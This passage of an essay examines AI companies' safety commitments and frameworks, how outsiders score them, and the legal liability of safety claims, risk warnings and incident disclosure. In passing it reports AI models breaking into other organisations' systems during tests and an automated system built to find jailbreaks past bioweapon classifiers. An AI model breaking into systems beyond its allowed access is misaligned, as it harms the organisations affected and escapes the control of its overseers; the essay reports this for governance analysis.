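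The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. On the protection of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and just one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company might protect its weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Apple also had less than six months to act, and some of the companies that scored zero for protecting weights hardly develop models at all. The study is better evidence that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises than that the companies had broken them.

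The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, and that companies report on each commitment, perhaps after six months. Anthropic now has a web page that matches its practices to several voluntary commitments. This is a step in that direction, but the page mostly describes activities. For example, the company writes that it runs evaluations "at defined intervals" without stating the intervals there.

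Vague wording is common in safety frameworks too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development.

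These scores rate what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short framework could do badly. It is also debatable whether AI developers should already match industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies can't dismiss all of the missing commitments as impractical, because a competitor has already made many of them. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its score of 34 per cent describes an older version.

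The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' practices as well as their written policies. Seven experts judged nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The experts criticised the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause. The institute concluded that safety frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

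These grades are best read as informed opinions. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and its index partly reflects whether companies answered its survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Still, its finding about vague thresholds agrees with that of Stelling and colleagues, who used a different method.

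### Anthropic grades its own roadmap

Anthropic's safety roadmap is a rare case in which a developer publishes dated goals and then reports what became of them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the outcome of five that the company set in February 2026:

| Goal | Target date | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March, with no new goal afterwards |
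| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April, but the first phase of one project moved from 15 May to 30 September |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders in its reward programme | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

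This is a respectable record, and Anthropic makes it unusually easy to examine. It keeps the old wording of each goal beside the new one, so readers can see what has changed. For most goals, it also stated in advance whether it had high or moderate confidence of meeting them. Once enough deadlines have passed, outsiders could check whether it meets its high-confidence goals more often than the others.

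The jailbreak goal came closest to meeting all five conditions for a checkable promise. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways past the classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons. It compared the system's results with those of the outsiders on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

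However, Anthropic designed this comparison and judged the result itself. The 24 comparisons reused the same eight questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate ones would be. The goal was to get better at finding weaknesses, which makes customers safer only if the company then repairs them.

The retired goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data regularly against Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave. It tried this, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments about the model's behaviour less extensively than it had intended. In its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal merely because it can't carry it out, but an outsider can't tell how much it dropped this goal because the idea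 was poor and how much because it fell short.

Some of the goals are almost impossible to miss. For example, by 15 January 2027, Anthropic will either publish a proposal on how governments could control the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. It would fail only by saying nothing. A goal like this can still prevent a company from quietly dropping a subject, but meeting it doesn't show that safety has improved.

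### Dates in the White House accord

The newest voluntary commitments have deadlines that the 2023 ones lacked. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI) on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

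These are only promises to follow a procedure, but on 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and any company that can't will have missed the deadline for hiring one. The minimum standards aren't due until a month later, so in January the auditors may have to check each company against its own rules.

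## Legal liability for safety claims and warnings

The White House accord is voluntary, so a company that has no auditor on 1 January risks little more than embarrassment. Making a false statement about safety is riskier, because regulators, customers or investors may sue. A careful lawyer will therefore want to review a safety statement before the company publishes it. Advising the company is hard, because the same warning can protect it in one lawsuit and serve as evidence against it in another.

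### Evidence for advertising claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that treat customers deceptively or unfairly. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm.

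Neither test requires a guarantee. In a statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the FTC (2014) said that it "does not require perfect security" and that a breach alone does not mean a company has violated the law. In each of the 50 data security cases it had brought by then, the FTC had asked whether the company's precautions were reasonable given how much sensitive data the company held, how large and complex its operations were, and what better protection would have cost.

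By this standard, one theft through the bill-paying agent would not put its maker in breach. But if the company could have added the 50-euro payment limit with a week's programming and didn't, the FTC might call its precautions unreasonable. And if the company had advertised "No thief can take your money", the first theft would prove the claim false, and the company could be held liable for making it.

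The FTC expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. In November 2024 the agency accused Evolv Technologies of claiming, without adequate support, that its AI scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The scanners were in more than 800 American schools. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent.

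Evolv could have told schools how many knives its scanners missed and how many false alarms they gave at each setting. In 2023 it admitted that a new, more sensitive setting would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and perhaps require extra staff. A school that had known this before signing a multi-year contract might have bought ordinary metal detectors instead.

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, described Evolv's claims as "false and unsubstantiated". "Unsubstantiated" matters more to AI developers, because if a company says its agent is safe but has no tests to support this, the FTC can act before anyone is harmed.

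The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts and barred Evolv from misrepresenting its products, but it included no fine. One commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, objected even to the cancellations, citing a 2021 Supreme Court decision that the FTC cannot recover customers' money in this type of lawsuit. NBC Chicago reported that the SEC was also investigating Evolv and that investors were suing it for overstating what the scanners could do.

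Companies can avoid much of this risk by being vague. American courts treat unmeasurable boasts as "puffery", which no reasonable buyer would rely on. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. "We take safety seriously" would probably be puffery too. "It is safe" is closer to a factual claim, at least on the set-up screen of an agent that handles money. OpenAI's goal of making its Atlas browser agent "meaningfully more secure with every iteration" is somewhere in between.

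This doctrine is sensible for pizza advertising, but it gives AI companies a bad incentive because more useful statements carry more legal risk. A company that publishes "12 of 1,000 attacks succeeded" could face a lawsuit if it left out the attacks that embarrassed it, while a competitor that publishes only general praise probably could not.

Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the FTC had sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. With these documents, the FTC can compare what the companies told customers with what they knew at the time. Although an investigation is not an accusation, Anthropic told investors that this one could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models.

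### When "could" means "did"

A landlord who tells a new tenant "The cellar could flood" while the cellar is under a foot of water misleads the tenant, even though the statement is true. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has applied this reasoning to companies' warnings to investors.

In March 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that had let outside developers see users' private data for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already told investors that security failures could harm its business. In its next two quarterly reports, it said its risk factors had not materially changed and did not mention the bug. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that investors could sue, because a warning that describes a risk as purely hypothetical can mislead when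 the harm has already occurred. The court dismissed claims over Alphabet's more general statements about its commitment to privacy, partly as puffery. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million.

The second case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their permission. Facebook knew this when it warned in its annual report for 2016 that people could gain improper access to users' data and that this could harm its business. Facebook argued that the warning was accurate because the scandal had not yet harmed the business. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2023 because the improper access had already occurred. The Supreme Court heard arguments but dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without deciding the question.

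In both rulings, the judges decided only that the investors had alleged enough for their lawsuits to continue, not that the company had defrauded anyone. Courts elsewhere have been more lenient. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, based in Ohio, suggested that people don't read a list of future risks as a report on the present. But regulators have also adopted the stricter view. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay the SEC $4 million after the agency found that the company had described hacking as a hypothetical risk when it knew that hackers had already broken in.

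These cases probably influenced how Anthropic worded its October 2026 prospectus. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". With the words "have been", Anthropic acknowledged that the risk had already materialised, which Facebook did not do in its warning. Anthropic also disclosed its models' break-ins at other organisations as past events. Mills reports that the company said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Investors could hold this factual claim against the company if its records showed otherwise.

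Anthropic also had to keep the warnings up to date. On 2 November it added that it had already been late to notice an acceleration in its research. Without that addition, it would have been in roughly the landlord's position.

### Predictions in a first share offering

Companies must also make predictions that may turn out to be wrong. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour to protect listed companies that make them. It covers a prediction if the company accompanies it with meaningful warnings about what might prevent it from coming true, or if the investors who sue can't prove that the speaker knew it was false.

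Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, from the safe harbour for predictions. Investors know less about a new company, and its owners have a strong reason to exaggerate. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that this is an initial public offering, so the safe harbour did not cover the predictions inside.

The company still had some protection under "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine developed by judges. A court reads a prediction together with the warnings around it and asks whether the whole would mislead a reasonable investor. The warnings have to be specific, and they can't excuse a false statement about the present or the past. If the company falsely said "Our monitoring has never failed", a paragraph about the limits of technology would not protect it.

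Investors rarely sue a company for being too pessimistic, so the doctrine mainly protects optimistic statements. Anthropic told investors that AI, "if managed well", could bring cures for major diseases within reach. Its lawyers had good reason to surround such hopes with warnings, which may partly explain why its risk section runs to 69,800 words. Meta's had 15,600, according to a chart Mills published.

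The money at stake is enormous. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in November. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Their damages depend on how far the value of the shares has fallen below the offering price. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If a false statement came to light and the shares were worth $63 when the buyers sued, the most they could claim together would be:

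980 million × ($83 − $63) = $19.6 billion

Anthropic could reduce this by proving that other events had caused part of the fall.

Putting "we believe" in front of a statement gives only limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. If a company writes "We believe our monitoring is effective" but has never tested it, investors may be able to sue even if the company was sincere.

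### Whom a warning binds

Several critics doubt that Anthropic's most serious warnings bind it to anything. Ervine (2026) discussed such warnings in *Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator’s ‘Judgment Day’?*, published on a blog for securities lawyers months before Anthropic's filing. She wrote that risk factors exist to describe what makes an investment risky and "to protect the company against lawsuits", and asked, half jokingly, who could sue after AI had caused human extinction. No lawsuit can compensate anyone for a catastrophe of that size. DMNews objects in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) that nobody consulted people who aren't buying shares.

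The wording is evasive too. Anthropic's sentence about extinction begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk in the filing only in the passive voice. The sentence would be true even if only one employee had expressed a concern. It doesn't show investors what the company itself believes, although Nolan notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent.

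The State of AI, a news site, made the opposite argument shortly before Anthropic filed. It argued that talking about existential risk had for years had few drawbacks for the company and had helped distinguish it from competitors. Now Anthropic would have to state the risks in a prospectus signed by its officers and directors, for an offering underwritten by large banks. All of them can be liable if the prospectus is misleading.

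This reply is right about accuracy, since Anthropic must answer to its investors for what the filing states and what it leaves out. But the company did not promise in its warnings to make its models any safer, so the warnings are not commitments. Someone who owns no shares can't sue over a misleading prospectus. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a "Public Risk Statement" for everyone else, covering matters such as who checks the AI's work and whether they have the authority to overrule it.

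Anthropic's warnings may help outsiders who sue it. A victim suing for negligence generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the company failed to take reasonable care. ABC News quotes Anthropic telling investors that its most capable models have shown capabilities that could provide "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking to develop chemical or biological weapons. If someone killed people with a weapon made with help from one of these models, the company could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the danger. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its own public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation".

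Saying less about safety would not protect Anthropic as much as a lawyer might think. A court could still order the company to hand over test results it had left out of its public statements, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn people about a danger it knew of.

Disclosure is not a reliable defence either. In *Nobody Can Read the Prospectus*, Levine (2026) describes companies that answer angry shareholders by pointing to the page where they disclosed the problem, and writes that this "doesn't work that often."

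### California's law on statements about catastrophe

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also forbids developers with annual revenue above $500 million to mislead the public about whether they follow their safety frameworks.

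The law makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic seems to have believed what it wrote about its classifiers in its February 2026 risk report, although they were not running on its contractors' platforms. It is harder to decide whether that belief was reasonable. The classifiers had been off there for about nine months, and an engineer who looked for the logs would have found none. But the gap affected only those platforms, and a court might find the error too small to be material.

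SB 53 also turns some voluntary promises into legal duties by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this duty when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and the group argued that a phrase OpenAI had written in its framework then required safeguards against a model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the wording required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and said it had complied.

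A developer can reduce this risk by promising less in the document the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations in California and Europe. It kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic had already published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A promise made only in the voluntary document may fall outside the duty to comply, although a false statement about keeping it could still break the rule on misleading statements. Developers can also change the framework the law covers if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

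Only California's attorney general can seek penalties for these violations, and the maximum is $1 million for each. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

### The European Commission's powers

European fines can be much larger than California's. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also impose these fines on a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, which could include playing down an incident.

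Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their models' break-ins during tests. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, does not cover these events because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, a model could do serious damage during such a test without its developer violating the Act.

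### The L'Aquila trial

Reassurance can also lead to criminal charges. In early 2009 a series of small earthquakes alarmed the people of L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, and a local technician was predicting a large one from radon measurements. On 31 March Italy's Civil Protection Department brought a national commission of experts to the city. Before they met, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that according to the scientists there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. When the reporter asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed.

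Small tremors don't make a city safe in this way. It would take about 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6. The experts were more careful in their meeting. According to the minutes, one of them considered a large earthquake unlikely in the short term but said nobody could rule it out. However, they did not publicly correct De Bernardinis.

Six days later, at 3:30 a.m., a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives testified that some victims used to spend the night outdoors after a strong tremor, but had stayed in bed this time because the authorities had told them not to worry.

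In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused them of assessing the risk superficially and reassuring the public without good reason, but many newspapers wrongly reported that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeals court cleared the six experts. It held De Bernardinis responsible for the reassurance and reduced his sentence to a suspended term of two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

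The courts ultimately punished the man who had said there was no danger and cleared the people who had said a large earthquake was unlikely but possible. That offers some comfort to advisers who admit uncertainty. But the experts spent two years with a conviction and another year under the threat of one, while an expert who had refused to attend the meeting in L'Aquila would not have been charged. The commission's chairman resigned the day after the first verdict, and other members also left.

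Fear of liability may also lead officials to warn too often. Three months after the convictions, authorities in the Garfagnana district of Tuscany advised people to spend a night outdoors because seismologists thought a strong tremor was possible. Thousands did, and no strong tremor came. The advice may have been sensible, but after several false alarms residents might ignore the next warning.

### Is disclosure or silence punished more?

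Companies often argue that liability discourages candour, and recent events give this argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, and they now face document demands from the FTC and probably an investigation in Europe. According to Curi, the FTC had subpoenaed only these two AI companies by late October, although it planned to send demands to others. A competitor that kept quiet about a similar incident would so far have avoided this scrutiny.

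However, the disclosures did not deter investors. DMNews reports that Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17 per cent above the offering price, though nobody knows what they would have sold for if the company had had nothing to disclose.

Concealing a problem can add to a company's legal liability once somebody discovers it. Disclosing the Google+ bug in March 2018 would have embarrassed Alphabet, but the $350 million settlement arose from what the company left out of its reports. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million of Uber's customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and did not tell the public for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with American states. A jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

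These cases are a biased sample, because we hear only about the secrets that came out. Suppose that disclosing an incident will certainly cost a company $10 million, while hiding it will cost $100 million if anyone finds out. Hiding it is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below:

10 / 100 = 10 per cent

A manager who thinks only about money will therefore stay silent about most incidents that outsiders are unlikely to notice, even though the penalty for silence is ten times as large. But the chance of discovery can change quickly, as it probably did for Anthropic after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

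Hospitals have tested the claim more directly. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when its care had been at fault. In 2010 Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported that the monthly rate of new lawsuits had fallen from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, and the programme combined disclosure with compensation, so disclosure may not explain the whole drop. Still, telling patients about errors did not lead to the surge in lawsuits that many lawyers would have predicted.

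Liability thus discourages candour mainly where companies are likely to escape it by staying silent. Abolishing liability would remove the legal risk of disclosure, but it would also remove the $100 million penalty for hiding an incident and leave victims without compensation.

### What a rule protecting honest disclosure would need

Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of disclosing safety problems without reducing liability for the harm those problems cause. American courts already do something similar with repairs. If a shop fixes a broken stair after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because owners might otherwise leave stairs broken. Aviation has a closer model. An American pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but the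 protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

A similar rule for AI developers would need several conditions:

- It should protect the disclosure and not the conduct. A company whose systems Claude entered could still sue Anthropic and obtain its logs, but it could not present the announcement itself as an admission of fault.
- The disclosure must be prompt and specific. It should state what happened, when, whom it affected and what the developer has changed. "AI carries risks" would earn nothing.
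- An honest mistake should not cost the developer its protection, provided that it explained how it had looked and corrected the error as soon as it found it.
- A developer that leaves out something important it knows should lose the protection altogether.
- Hiding an incident must become riskier, through outside audits, protection for employees who report concealment, and penalties that grow with the length of the silence.

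Victims' lawyers could fairly object that an announcement is sometimes the best evidence they have, particularly when the developer controls all the logs. The developer should therefore have to preserve the records behind any disclosure and hand them over if a court asks. The rule should also leave regulators free to investigate what a developer has disclosed. Otherwise, a developer could block an investigation by announcing the incident first.

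In July, Anthropic announced three incidents, and it later added a fourth. Under the third condition, the rule would protect the announcement if Anthropic had searched reasonably and corrected the count promptly. If Anthropic had instead answered Casar's question by declaring that there were only three incidents, it would have claimed more than its search could show, and the protection should not apply.
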